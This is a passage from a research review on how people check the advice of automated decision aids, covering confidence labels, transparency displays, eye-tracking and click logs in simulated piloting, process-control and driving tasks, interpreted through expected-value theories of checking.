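Suppose high-confidence and low-confidence advice came up equally often, and rejecting wrong advice always led to the right response. A pilot who followed all the advice would be right 57% of the time, while one who used only the confidence display, following high-confidence advice and rejecting the rest, would be right 82% of the time.

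The labels in the vehicle task were much less useful by themselves, because a student who checked nothing should have accepted even the low-confidence advice. The same was true in the ship task, where the aid was right on more than half of the hard problems. The labels could improve decisions in these experiments only if students combined them with their own reading of the evidence, either by looking more closely or by changing how readily they accepted what they saw.

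The benefit to the pilots is therefore poor evidence that stated confidence makes people check. McGuirl and Sarter also found that pilots with the confidence display were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This is slightly better evidence of checking, since the pilots may have been watching the aircraft more carefully. But the display kept changing as they flew, so a drop in the aid's confidence could also have prompted the reversal.

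The pilots were also trained professionals, while most of the other experiments used students. Expertise may have helped the pilots use the display, but it can't explain the contrast by itself, because the display gave them an easy way to improve and the students' labels did not.

### When there is nothing more to check

Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley ran experiments in which people judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image. An aid offered its own answer and sometimes also rated the strength of its evidence. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* reports that people performed similarly with and without these ratings. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* (2019), Bartlett and McCarley tried other formats, including percentages and odds such as 39 to 1, and again found no benefit.

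In principle, graded advice should help with this task. Suppose the image looks orange to someone, with odds of 3 to 1, but the aid answers blue. If the aid's odds are 39 to 1 and its evidence is independent, the combined odds favour blue by 13 to 1. If its odds are only 2 to 1, the combined odds favour orange by 3 to 2. Someone who is told only "blue" can't tell these cases apart.

People seem to have trouble with this kind of combination, especially when the aid is good. According to *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), people made nearly the best possible use of an aid that was close to chance, but fell further short as the aid became more reliable. According to *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis that compared aids with reliabilities of 60%, 85% and 96%, people do well with poor aids because the best way to use a nearly worthless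 aid is to ignore it, which people find easy.

The vehicle experiment fits this pattern. The students' bias was close to ideal when the advice was 60% likely to be right but far from ideal when it was 90% likely. In both tasks, people gave their own judgement too much weight when the aid deserved more weight.

We can learn little about checking from these experiments, however, because the dots were the only evidence and everyone had to look at them to do the task. In the vehicle task, people could skip the map, the weights or the bar graphs, so a label could have a greater effect on what they looked at.

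Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave participants no way to check an aid's advice. Forty-one students saw a simulated radar image for one second and had to decide whether it contained an enemy target. After the image disappeared, the aid displayed its confidence that a target was present, as 25%, 50% or 75%. These figures were accurate, so 75% of the images rated 75%, for example, contained a target.

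With clear images, students reported a target in 18.4 of 24 cases at 75% confidence and in 8.2 of 24 at 25%. When there was no target, they wrongly reported one 63% of the time at the higher confidence and 26% at the lower. They found about 81% of real targets at 75% confidence and 59% at 25%, calculated from these averages. As in the vehicle task, higher confidence led to more correct and more incorrect acceptances, although nobody could look at the image again.

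Spain and Bliss suggest that the extra false alarms resemble automation bias, in which people use an aid's answer as a shortcut and stop processing the information themselves. But the students had already seen all the information they would get. When targets are more common, someone who is unsure should report them more often, even though this produces more false alarms. The experiment shows that stated confidence can change both hit rates and correct rejection rates without any change in checking.

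People may also ignore confidence displays. In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, Price (2012) studied a more everyday task, choosing a prescription drug plan with the help of an aid. Price tried several ways of showing the aid's confidence, including faces, but none improved decisions or changed trust compared with not showing it. Price doubted whether people had used the information and recommended testing such displays against a control group before using them in practice.

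### Reliability learned over a whole session

Gegoff and colleagues varied the Recommender's reliability between participants but kept it constant for each person, so participants had a whole session to learn how far to rely on it. The Recommender was 65% reliable for half of the 193 participants and 90% reliable for the other half. Each half was split between a high-transparency display and a medium-transparency one, which showed the Recommender's final scores but not the calculations behind them.

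Participants heard that the aid was either "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable", without exact figures. They completed 120 missions, with up to 60 seconds for each. After each mission, they learned whether the plan and the information behind it had been correct. An expected-value account predicts that people will check the less reliable aid more closely, just as it predicts closer checking of low-confidence advice.

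As predicted, correct decisions took longer with the less reliable aid (17.2 seconds on average) than with the more reliable one (14.3 seconds). Gegoff and colleagues also analysed 90 missions that were identical in both conditions, including the Recommender's advice, and found the same effects or stronger ones. Having more incorrect advice to reject therefore does not fully explain the slower decisions, which makes them better evidence of checking than the decision times in the later confidence experiment. Even so, participants may have read the display no more closely and only needed more persuasion before accepting a plan from an aid they distrusted.

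Hit rates were 0.93 with the reliable aid and 0.88 with the less reliable one. They were clearly lower with the less reliable aid when the display had medium transparency, but reliability made no significant difference when transparency was high. Participants with the high-transparency display therefore seem to have been able to recognise good advice from an aid with a poor record.

A hit was harder to achieve in this experiment than in the later one because participants had to accept a correct plan and also judge correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. The lower hit rate may therefore reflect unfounded suspicion about the details as well as a tendency to reject good plans.

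The results for incorrect advice are less clear. Under high transparency, participants rejected 76% of the less reliable aid's incorrect recommendations and 65% of the more reliable aid's, as would happen if they checked the more reliable aid less carefully. Hit rates under high transparency did not differ significantly, so the change looks more like a gain in sensitivity than the results for confidence labels do.

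But the evidence for this difference is weak. Across both displays, reliability had no significant effect on correct rejections (p = 0.11). Its interaction with transparency was not significant either (p = 0.12), so the experiment did not establish that reliability had a different effect under high transparency than under medium transparency, where the researchers found no effect. The difference under high transparency was significant only in a planned comparison. The reported p value of 0.02 matches a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.04.

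At 90% reliability, the Recommender gave inaccurate information in only 12 of 120 missions, and in some of those its plan was still right, so each participant's correct rejection rate in that condition is based on fewer than 12 decisions. A small drop in hit rates with the less reliable aid could also account for part of the apparent gain in sensitivity. A drop from 95% to 93%, for example, would remove about half of the gain.

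Participants had a lower correct rejection rate and decided faster with the reliable aid, which Gegoff and colleagues interpret as a sign that people examined its information less. They connect this with theories of supervisory monitoring and attentional control. High transparency did not prevent the lower rejection rate, since participants rejected 65% of the reliable aid's errors with the high-transparency display and 67% with the medium-transparency one.

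Gegoff and colleagues also admit that they could not tell from their data whether people had failed to check the information or had looked at it without understanding it. If people don't look, a designer can try to draw their attention to the right part of the display, whereas people who look without understanding need a clearer display or better training. To tell the two cases apart, Gegoff and colleagues recommend tracking people's eyes or covering the information until people ask to see it.

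## Checking observed directly: eye movements and requests for raw data

Researchers studying other kinds of automation have recorded checking directly, by tracking people's eyes or logging their requests for data. Both methods show whether people looked at the information before they acted, but not how they interpreted it.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, cites Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) among several studies in which automation with high, constant reliability led to complacency. Moray and Inagaki's argument implies that a record of what people looked at is better evidence of complacency than a count of the failures they missed.

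### Looking at automation that sometimes fails

In *When automation fails*, Stasch and Mack recorded the eye movements of 48 people doing four flight tasks at once on a computer screen. The main task was to use a joystick to keep a moving cursor in the centre of a square. Participants also had to respond to gauges and lights, change radio frequencies and keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Automation could take over only the joystick task. It worked throughout in one condition, failed half the time in another and was absent in a third.

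The researchers also varied how much the joystick task mattered. Participants were to prioritize it in stormy weather and treat all four tasks as equally important in good weather. The table shows the average number of times their eyes settled on the joystick task.

| Automation of the joystick task | All tasks equal | Joystick task first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 188 | 281 | 234 |
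| Failing half the time | 448 | 483 | 465 |
| None | 473 | 478 | 476 |

People looked at the task about twice as often when its automation was unreliable, a difference of more than one standard deviation. Some of those looks were for steering rather than checking, because participants needed to see the cursor to steer it, but steering can't explain the whole difference. If participants steered for half the time and looked as often then as they did without automation, they must have looked almost as often while the automation was working, at a rate equivalent to about 455 looks over a whole session. They seem to have monitored the unreliable automation nearly as closely as if they had been doing the job themselves.

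Compared with the unreliable condition, reliable automation reduced participants' looks at the joystick task by 231 and increased their looks at the other three tasks by 225 in total. Performance on those three tasks was also best with reliable automation. Expected-value theories predict this pattern when looking at one task means looking less at the others.

The effect of priority is harder to interpret. Giving the joystick task priority increased looks at it by half when the automation was reliable, but had no clear effect in the other two conditions. This is the opposite of what the multiplicative version of SEEV predicts, since importance should matter least where people expect nothing to happen. However, participants received a score after each trial based on how often their eyes moved between tasks. In the stormy condition they scored higher for moving their eyes less, so they had a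 reason to keep looking at the joystick task even if they learned nothing from it.

The experiment also compared two extremes, automation that failed half the time and automation that never failed, and participants could see every failure for themselves. Stasch and Mack measured how well people steered in the two seconds after a failure, and steering was slightly better when the joystick task came first. They did not measure how many failures people noticed.

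### Checking for missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

Clicks can show what a person wanted to know more precisely than eye movements can. Bahner and colleagues counted clicks in an earlier version of the life-support simulation. The aid sounded an alarm when a fault occurred and diagnosed the fault, and it could fail at either task.

The researchers analysed data from 23 engineering students, who all heard in training that the aid could fail and that they should check the system. For about half, the aid handled all ten training faults correctly. For the others, it gave no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults.

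The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly. The researchers counted how many readings students opened in the two minutes before each of these faults, while the aid was reporting nothing wrong. Those who had experienced missed alarms opened 19.1 readings a minute, compared with 14.4 for the others. The difference was large, about 0.9 standard deviations, but with so few students it was only just statistically significant.

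The alarm did not sound for the tenth fault. Among students who had only heard a warning about failures, 80% did not respond before a reading went far out of range, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the alarm failed again at the thirteenth fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. One missed alarm during the test apparently changed the first group's behavior far more than the warning had.

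The click counts do not fully explain who noticed the tenth fault. Students who caught it had not opened significantly more readings beforehand than students who missed it. Even the less active group opened a reading about every four seconds, but its members may have opened the wrong readings, or the right ones at the wrong time.

Missed alarms in training had no detectable effect on how closely students checked the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis before ordering a repair. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

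Here, however, checking did predict who would catch the mistake. Over the first nine faults, students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings, while those who later accepted it opened 49%, a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations. The aid was still working perfectly then, so the difference reflects a habit of checking, not a response to something odd about the last fault.

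Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) in which the aid failed in the opposite way during training. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not open more readings while the aid reported nothing wrong. In both experiments, students became more careful only about the function that had failed. By contrast, Muir and Moray (1996) had found that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another.

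Expected-value theories fit the narrower response better. A missed alarm is evidence that faults can occur while the aid is silent, so checking the readings is more valuable then. It is much weaker evidence about whether the aid's diagnoses are right. If people can limit their suspicion to one function of an aid, they may also limit it to the cases the aid labels as uncertain. But these students had seen the aid fail, rather than only reading that it might.

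### Which readings people stop opening

Manzey and colleagues used a stricter measure of checking. In the first of their two experiments, with 56 students, they separated the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis from those that were useful but not essential. Over two hours with a correct aid, students opened fewer of the inessential readings but still opened about 93.5% of the necessary ones. The researchers interpret this as students learning to check more efficiently. Once the necessary readings have shown whether a diagnosis is right, opening another has no expected value.

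Students checked a little less when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for faults that required two readings, 93.1% for those that required three or four, and 91.1% for the most complex faults, which also required trying two interventions.

Most of the skipping on complex faults came from students who had the most automated of three aids. All three aids made the same diagnoses. The first left the rest to the student, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Students with the third aid ordered a repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two groups. On the most complex faults, the students with the third aid usually opened the readings but left out the interventions.

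A wrong diagnosis was equally likely with all three aids, so the chance of finding a mistake does not easily explain the difference. Manzey and colleagues suggest that students with the third aid, who never had to operate the controls after ordering a repair, carried this habit of inaction into their checking.

The 93.5% in this experiment is much higher than the 60% that Bahner and colleagues found, but the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. A student who opens every necessary reading but none of the merely useful ones gets a perfect score if only necessary readings count, and a lower one if useful readings count too. Students in the later experiment also accepted the wrong diagnosis less often (43% compared with 74%).

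Nearly all the students opened nearly all the readings, so the number opened no longer predicted who would catch the mistake, but the time spent on them did. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who accepted it spent no longer than usual. Before the mistake, the two groups had spent about the same time per reading, so those who rejected the diagnosis probably slowed down because they noticed that something did not fit.

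### Checking after a wrong diagnosis

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested how a mistake by the aid affects later checking. They divided 88 students into four equal groups. For two groups, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave every group either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before making a final mistake.

| First diagnosis | Correct diagnoses before the final mistake | Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis |
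|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 6 of 22 |
| Correct | 20 | 3 of 22 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 of 22 |
| Wrong | 20 | 2 of 22 |

About 20% of students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with about 5% of those who had. In the two groups with the longer run, students who had seen an early mistake opened 97.4% of the necessary readings and the others opened 92.0%, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Students without that experience therefore skipped about three times as many readings. The difference lasted for the whole two hours.

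An expected-value account predicts the direction of this effect. One simple way to estimate the chance of another mistake is to add one to the number of mistakes so far, add two to the number of cases, and divide the first by the second. After 20 correct diagnoses, the estimate is 1 in 22, or about 5%. If there was also an early mistake, it is 2 in 23, or about 9%. A check is therefore worth nearly twice as much to a student who has seen a mistake.

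The same estimate of the chance of a mistake falls as the aid gives more correct diagnoses. After 5 correct diagnoses, it is 14% if the aid made no early mistake and 25% if it made one. If students had weighed this chance against the effort of checking, they might have checked less as the session went on, but neither group measurably did. Students were also no more likely to accept the final mistake after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. These results are not strong evidence against the theory, because a few clicks may have been worth the effort even when the chance of a mistake was only 5%.

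Incomplete checking explains only some of the wrong decisions. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, 6 had skipped a necessary reading and 5 had opened all the necessary readings. Incomplete checks preceded about 55% of such decisions here, 39% in the researchers' first experiment and 80% in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. A label that persuades people to open the data would help only those who would not otherwise have opened it.

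### An uncertainty display that changed where drivers looked

The aid in the life-support simulation never indicated its confidence in a diagnosis. None of these experiments recorded what people opened or looked at while a decision aid stated its confidence in each recommendation. The closest recordings come from simulators of automated cars, where a display shows the car's uncertainty while the driver does something else. These drivers are deciding whether to watch the road in case they have to take over, rather than judging a recommendation.

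In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues had 34 people sit through a 20-minute motorway drive while searching for targets on a tablet. They added fog, which cut visibility from about 1,000 metres to about 90, because it makes a car's sensors less reliable. One group had a display behind the steering wheel with an animated heartbeat, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear conditions to 140 in the thickest fog. The other group had no such display.

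The researchers used eye-tracking glasses to compare where drivers looked during 40 seconds of clear conditions and during the next 40 seconds, in thick fog. Among drivers with the display, the road's share of looking time rose by about 22 percentage points in the fog, and the tablet's share fell by the same amount. Drivers without the display did not significantly change how they divided their attention in the same fog.

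Those drivers could have seen the fog by looking up. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Louw and Merat (2017) in which fog changed people's gaze without any uncertainty display, though they had no other task. The tablet may have kept drivers from noticing the fog, or they may not have realised that it affected the car.

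The heartbeat display also turned red for half a second each time uncertainty increased, so salience is another possible explanation. But a red flash is more likely to draw drivers' eyes to the display than to keep them on the road for much of the next 40 seconds. The drivers seem to have taken the display as a reason to watch the road, as SEEV would predict if the display raised their expectation of seeing something important there.

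At the end of the fog, the car came up behind a stopped vehicle and prompted the driver to take over, with seven seconds left before a collision. At the closest point, drivers with the display were 2.8 seconds from a collision on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. They also swerved less sharply.

Drivers with the display did not react significantly faster, at 2.1 seconds compared with 2.4. The benefit may have come from knowing what was around the car before the request, since they had also answered more questions about the traffic correctly when the researchers paused the simulation earlier in the drive. But the car alerted everyone to the failure, so the experiment does not show whether drivers with the display would have noticed it on their own.

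The display directed drivers' attention but also required some of it. Drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover request. They completed fewer searches than the other group, even in clear conditions, and reported more effort. In interviews, they complained about having to keep monitoring it. As in Senders's calculations, a changing display is another instrument that someone has to monitor. Kunze and colleagues suggest using displays that people can read with their peripheral vision.

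Total looking time is a poor test of the theory, because an uncertainty display can also show drivers when they may safely look away. Helldin and colleagues (2013), as summarised by Kunze and colleagues, showed drivers the car's uncertainty as a row of seven bars. These drivers spent longer looking away from the road than drivers without the bars, yet took over faster when they had to. Expected-value theories predict that people look more when uncertainty is high than when it is low, but they are compatible with either more or less looking overall.

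### An uncertainty display that did not

Gerber and colleagues tested a less demanding display on 215 people. Participants sat in a simulator that played a 14-minute recording of a real drive, with short documentaries on a see-through screen in front of the road. They had to remember what was in the documentaries and press a button whenever they noticed a special sign beside the road, and were told to give the signs priority.

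Before the experiment, 18 specialists watched the drive and rated how complex or unstable each moment was. The researchers used the average rating as the car's uncertainty. For one group, bars beside the video showed this uncertainty by growing and changing from green to red. For another group, when uncertainty was high, the picture disappeared and a message to check the environment appeared, while the sound continued. A third group had both the bars and the interruptions, and a fourth had only the video.

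The researchers had usable eye-tracking data from 209 people. The table shows how many seconds these people spent looking at the video screen. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Group | Whole drive | Low or medium uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 | 430 | 44 |
| Bars | 512 | 465 | 46 |
| Interruptions | 376 | 352 | 25 |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 | 332 | 23 |

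People with the bars looked at the screen for 39 seconds longer than people with only the video. The difference was not significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more. The last column is a better test of the prediction. Both groups did about 9% of their video watching when uncertainty was high. That share would have been lower for people with the bars if the bars had directed their attention to the road at the right moments.

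Interruptions reduced how much people looked at the screen, partly because the video disappeared, but people in both interruption groups also watched less when it was playing normally. Gerber and colleagues noticed in the eye-movement recordings that these people kept glancing at the road at regular intervals after the video returned. They suggest that the message may have reminded people of their responsibility to monitor the car.

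A reminder of this kind works differently from a confidence label because it increases monitoring in general instead of adjusting it to stated uncertainty. It made people look at the road more in calm traffic too, when there was less reason to look, though that may still be useful in a car.

The four groups did not differ significantly in how many signs they noticed or how quickly they responded, so the extra looking did not improve detection by the only measure available. Gerber and colleagues had added the signs mainly to give people a reason to watch the road, not to measure how well they understood the situation. Because the screen was see-through, the tracker could not distinguish looking at the video from looking at the road behind it, so the figures may overstate how much video people watched.

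### Why the two displays had different effects

Gerber and colleagues suggest that people treated the bars as optional. To act on them, people had to decide to stop watching something entertaining while they were absorbed in it. The searches on Kunze and colleagues' tablet were probably easier to leave.

The information in the bars was also less valuable. The bars rose when traffic was complex, for example when the car was merging onto a highway, and the video was directly in front of the road, so people could probably see much of this for themselves. In the other experiment, the tablet was on the centre console, and a driver looking at it could easily miss the fog.

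Participants in Gerber and colleagues' simulator also had less to lose, because the drive was a recording and ignoring the road carried no risk. The signs they had to spot appeared throughout the drive, so watching the road only when the bars were red would have been a poor way to find them. Kunze and colleagues' drivers had practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency manoeuvres, and knew they might have to avoid a crash.

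An expected-value account can therefore fit both results, but only after the fact. Neither experiment varied the stakes or the appeal of the other task, and the displays differed in several other ways, including the red flash. A stronger test would show all drivers the same display and vary what they stood to lose by not looking.

### Trust is an imperfect guide to checking

Researchers often ask people how much they trust an automated system, which is much easier than tracking their eyes. In Kunze and colleagues' simulator, drivers who looked more often at the road, the instruments or the display reported less trust. One more glance every ten seconds went with a trust rating about 3 points lower on a 100-point scale. Kunze and colleagues say this agrees with the results of Muir and Moray (1996) and Hergeth and colleagues (2016), the latter of whom studied drivers' gaze in automated cars.

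However, such a correlation does not show that distrust makes people look. For drivers who had the display, rising uncertainty could have both lowered their trust and made them look at the road. In Stasch and Mack's experiment, people trusted the reliable automation more and looked at it less, but its reliability could explain both.

Manzey and colleagues' second experiment separates trust from checking more clearly, because it measured both over four half-hour blocks. Among students who saw the aid make an early mistake, trust fell sharply and then recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but they did not check less as their trust returned. Among students who had seen no mistake, trust rose over the first three blocks, and they too kept checking about as much as before.

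Expected-value theories can explain why people's trust in an aid may not match how much they check it. Trust mostly reflects how likely people think the aid is to be right, but the decision to check also depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much work a check takes. Checking most diagnoses took the students only a few clicks, so they saved little effort by skipping the checks, even when they trusted the aid. In the car, each look at the road took time away from the search task, so a driver who trusted the car could find more targets by looking at the road less.

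## Risk, difficulty, effort and capacity: where checking departs from expected value

Checking is worth more when a mistake would have serious consequences, and less when checking takes a lot of effort. Most experiments on decision aids vary only how likely the aid is to be wrong. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore and colleagues, reports two experiments that tested other parts of the theory by letting people decide on each mission whether to see the aid's reasoning.

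### Asking to see the aid's reasoning

The students did the vehicle task with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. They could keep the low-transparency display or ask for the high-transparency one, with its bar graphs. In a pilot study, people had been more reluctant to ask than the researchers expected, so the researchers made sure the graphs appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen.

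In the first experiment, students previewed each mission for six seconds without seeing the advice or the vehicles' scores. They rated its difficulty from 1 to 10 and then chose a display. A label marked the mission as low or high risk, and a wrong choice on a high-risk mission reduced their bonus, which could reach 30 Australian dollars, by more. The second experiment had no preview, difficulty ratings or risk labels, and students could ask for the reasoning at any time during a mission.

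| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Share of missions on which they asked for the reasoning | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never asked | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always asked | 4 | 12 |
| Students who asked on some missions | 57 | 55 |

Students asked for the reasoning on missions they found harder. The average difficulty rating was 5.54 when they asked and 3.86 when they did not, a difference of about one standard deviation. Rating each mission may have given them the idea of choosing by difficulty, but in the second experiment, where nobody rated missions, 63% of the students who asked at least once still said afterwards that they had chosen this way. Expected-value theories predict this, because people are more likely to need help with a hard mission.

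Letting students choose the display did not make them better at telling correct advice from incorrect. In the first experiment, d′ was about the same whether they could choose or always had the low- or high-transparency display. In the second, the differences in d′ were not quite significant overall (p = 0.07). In the last of the three blocks, d′ was higher with the high-transparency display than with the low-transparency one, but students who could choose did not differ significantly from either group. With a choice, students accepted more correct advice than with the low-transparency display alone, but did not reject more incorrect advice.

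The researchers could not tell whether students did better on the missions where they asked for the reasoning, because those missions were probably harder. They were reluctant to conclude that students had asked too rarely. In the first experiment, high transparency did not raise d′ even when students had no choice about it, so students who went without it may have lost little. In an earlier experiment by Vered and colleagues (2020), which the researchers summarise, people asked for the reasoning on 68% of trials. They were faster than people who had to step through all of it, and about as accurate.

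Choosing may also take effort. In the first experiment, students reported a higher workload after the block in which they chose the display, even though that block had half as many missions as the other. The second experiment measured workload after every mission and found no significant difference.

### When higher stakes lead to more checking

The risk labels made little difference. Students asked for the reasoning on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Based on the reported test, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 9 percentage points.

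Expected-value theories do not always predict that higher stakes lead to more checking. Suppose a mistake costs 10 cents on a low-risk mission and 30 cents on a high-risk one. If the aid is right 80% of the time, a perfect check saves an average of 2 cents on the low-risk mission and 6 cents on the high-risk one. Only people who would need a saving of between 2 and 6 cents to make checking worth the effort should check high-risk missions but not low-risk ones. Everyone else should check both or neither.

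That could explain the students who always or never asked. But the other 57 asked on some missions and not on others, so they seem to have been near the point where the reasoning was just worth the effort. Higher stakes should have led them to ask more often.

Higher stakes did increase checking in an earlier experiment with a similar task and the same kind of bonus. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, let people verify the aid's advice with a calculator, but charged them for using it. On high-risk decisions, people were more likely to use the calculator and to reject incorrect advice, and they also reported a higher workload.

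The difference may arise because a calculator lets people work out the answer themselves, while the high-transparency display shows them the aid's calculations. People may ask for those calculations to avoid doing the arithmetic, which would be a reason to ask on hard missions whatever the stakes. In the experiment by Loft and colleagues, people with a more transparent display used the calculator less and were no more accurate, so they may have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

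*Adaptable Automation Transparency* also reports a combined analysis of six experiments with the vehicle task. As in the 2024 experiment, high transparency raised d′ because people accepted more correct advice, not because they rejected more incorrect advice. People were also more inclined to agree with the aid when transparency was high.

However, this does not explain why risk had no detectable effect on decision times, hit rates or correct rejection rates in the 2025 experiment. If students had studied the map more closely when they saw the high-risk label, at least one of these would probably have changed. The researchers doubt that students saw the risk as minimal, because they had told the students about the bonus. But the whole bonus averaged at most 20 cents a mission, so the students may have known that the risk differed but not cared much. The charge for the calculator may also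 have reminded people in the earlier experiment to weigh the charge for checking against the loss from a mistake.

### Small costs can stop a worthwhile search

A small cost can matter more than it should if a person considers each step of a check separately.

Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, and following its advice when it is wrong loses 10 units. An operator can tell whether the advice is right by opening two readings, and loses 0.4 units for each one opened. The first reading looks odd in all 20 cases where the advice is wrong, but also in 40 of the 80 where it is right. Even after an odd reading, the advice is right two times in three, so the operator should accept it unless they can open the second reading.

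An operator who plans ahead will open the first reading, and the second only if the first looks odd. This costs 0.64 units on average and prevents an average loss of 2, for a net gain of 1.36. An operator who considers only whether the next reading would change the decision will not open the first one if doing so has any cost, because that reading alone would not change the decision.

The life-support simulation is consistent with both kinds of operator. Students completed a smaller share of the necessary checks when a check took more steps, but those checks also took more effort in total. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by having a single click open both readings for 0.8 units. The short-sighted operator would now gain 1.2 units by checking. The operator who plans ahead would have been checking anyway and would be slightly worse off.

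A person can also give up less by checking if they have to wait anyway. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) with essentially the same simulation, in which the most automated aid carried out its repair plan unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. People spent longer checking that aid's diagnoses than those of a less automated one. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students could start the repair as soon as they confirmed the diagnosis, and those with the most automated aid spent the least time checking. Operators in the earlier experiment saved no time by confirming quickly, so they gave up less by checking. But time pressure and practice also differed between the aids in the earlier experiment, so its result is hard to interpret.

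### The ability to use what the display shows

The same display can be worth more to one person than to another. People vary in attention control capacity, the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions. Theories of attentional control describe what steers everyone's gaze, not this individual trait.

*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) compared no, medium and high transparency in the vehicle task. More transparency helped people with higher attention control capacity use the aid's advice more accurately, but did not help people with lower capacity.

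Expected-value theories can allow for this difference because they do not assume that information is equally useful to everyone. Suppose an aid is right in 75 of 100 cases. One person notices a problem in 70% of wrong recommendations and wrongly suspects 10% of right ones. If this person rejects whatever looks wrong, they avoid 17.5 mistakes and make 7.5 new ones, a net reduction of 10. Another person notices a problem in only 50% of wrong recommendations and wrongly suspects 30% of right ones. The same policy would avoid 12.5 mistakes and add 22.5, so this person would do better to accept all the advice and ignore the display.

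People with lower capacity should look at the reasoning less often if they know their capacity is lower. If they don't know, they may look just as often and gain nothing. Both patterns would produce the same accuracy scores, so researchers would need to record eye movements or requests for the reasoning to distinguish them.

It is also unclear what a capacity score measures. The Psychonomic Society's *How attentional control got too much attention* discusses work by Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025) on the difficulty of establishing attentional control as a single measurable trait. It suggests that attention may be a collection of abilities that varies from task to task. People with high scores may therefore have benefited from transparency because of another skill that both the tests and the vehicle task require, such as working quickly with numbers.

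### Opening the data without taking it in

In the second life-support experiment, five students opened every reading needed to expose the aid's final mistake but still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues wanted to know whether these students had noticed the contradiction and dismissed it, or had missed it. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided, and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

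Four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's wrong diagnosis would have predicted, when it was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two important readings compared. The fifth student knew about all the contradictory information but could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

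Manzey and colleagues conclude that students can keep opening readings as they were trained to after they have stopped paying attention to the contents. The numbers are small. Because the questions came after the decision, the three students may also have noticed the low flow briefly and then remembered what the diagnosis had led them to expect. Either way, the contradiction did not affect their decision.

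This is hard to explain with a theory that counts only the effort of getting information. The students had already clicked to bring up the number, and reading it properly would have taken very little more work. However, Tatasciore and colleagues apply the theory to how deeply people process information as well as to whether they look. If the aid has usually been right, a student expects the next reading to confirm the diagnosis, and so may barely glance at it.

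If that is correct, students should also often open readings without taking them in when the aid is right. Manzey and colleagues could not test this because they asked their questions only after the final mistake. An experimenter could test it by stopping the simulation after randomly chosen correct diagnoses and asking the same questions.

Telling people to be careful may not improve how they use automated advice. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some people doing the vehicle task received feedback whenever their trust in the aid was inappropriate. It instructed them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not make their use of the advice more accurate or increase the benefit of transparency. They may have ignored the instruction, or followed it without understanding the display any better.

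### Wrong beliefs about the aid and oneself

People can also misjudge what a check is worth. In the vehicle task, the value of a check depends on both the aid's reliability and how likely people are to choose correctly without the check. Suppose a student would be right 80% of the time without the high-transparency display and 88% of the time with it. If the student believes those figures are 90% and 92%, the display seems to offer a gain of 2 percentage points instead of 8.

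*Adaptable Automation Transparency* suggests that students may not have judged difficulty or their own ability well enough to know when they needed the reasoning. It proposes showing people a difficulty score for each mission, perhaps based on how well they have done on earlier missions without the aid.

Beliefs about the aid can be wrong because people learn slowly. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, treat an operator's judgement of the aid's reliability as a key influence on how well the two work together. Psychologists often model this kind of learning with a simple rule:

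new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With an α of 0.1, a person who thinks the aid is 80% reliable lowers the estimate to 72% after a mistake and raises it to 82% after a correct recommendation.

Suppose the aid's reliability suddenly drops from 90% to 60%. In the earlier example of a perfect check that costs 2 units and prevents a loss of 10, checking is worthwhile once the advice is less than 80% likely to be right. On average, the person's estimate of reliability falls below 80% after about 4 cases if α is 0.1, and after about 20 if α is 0.02. Until then, the slower learner gives up about 2 units per case by not checking.

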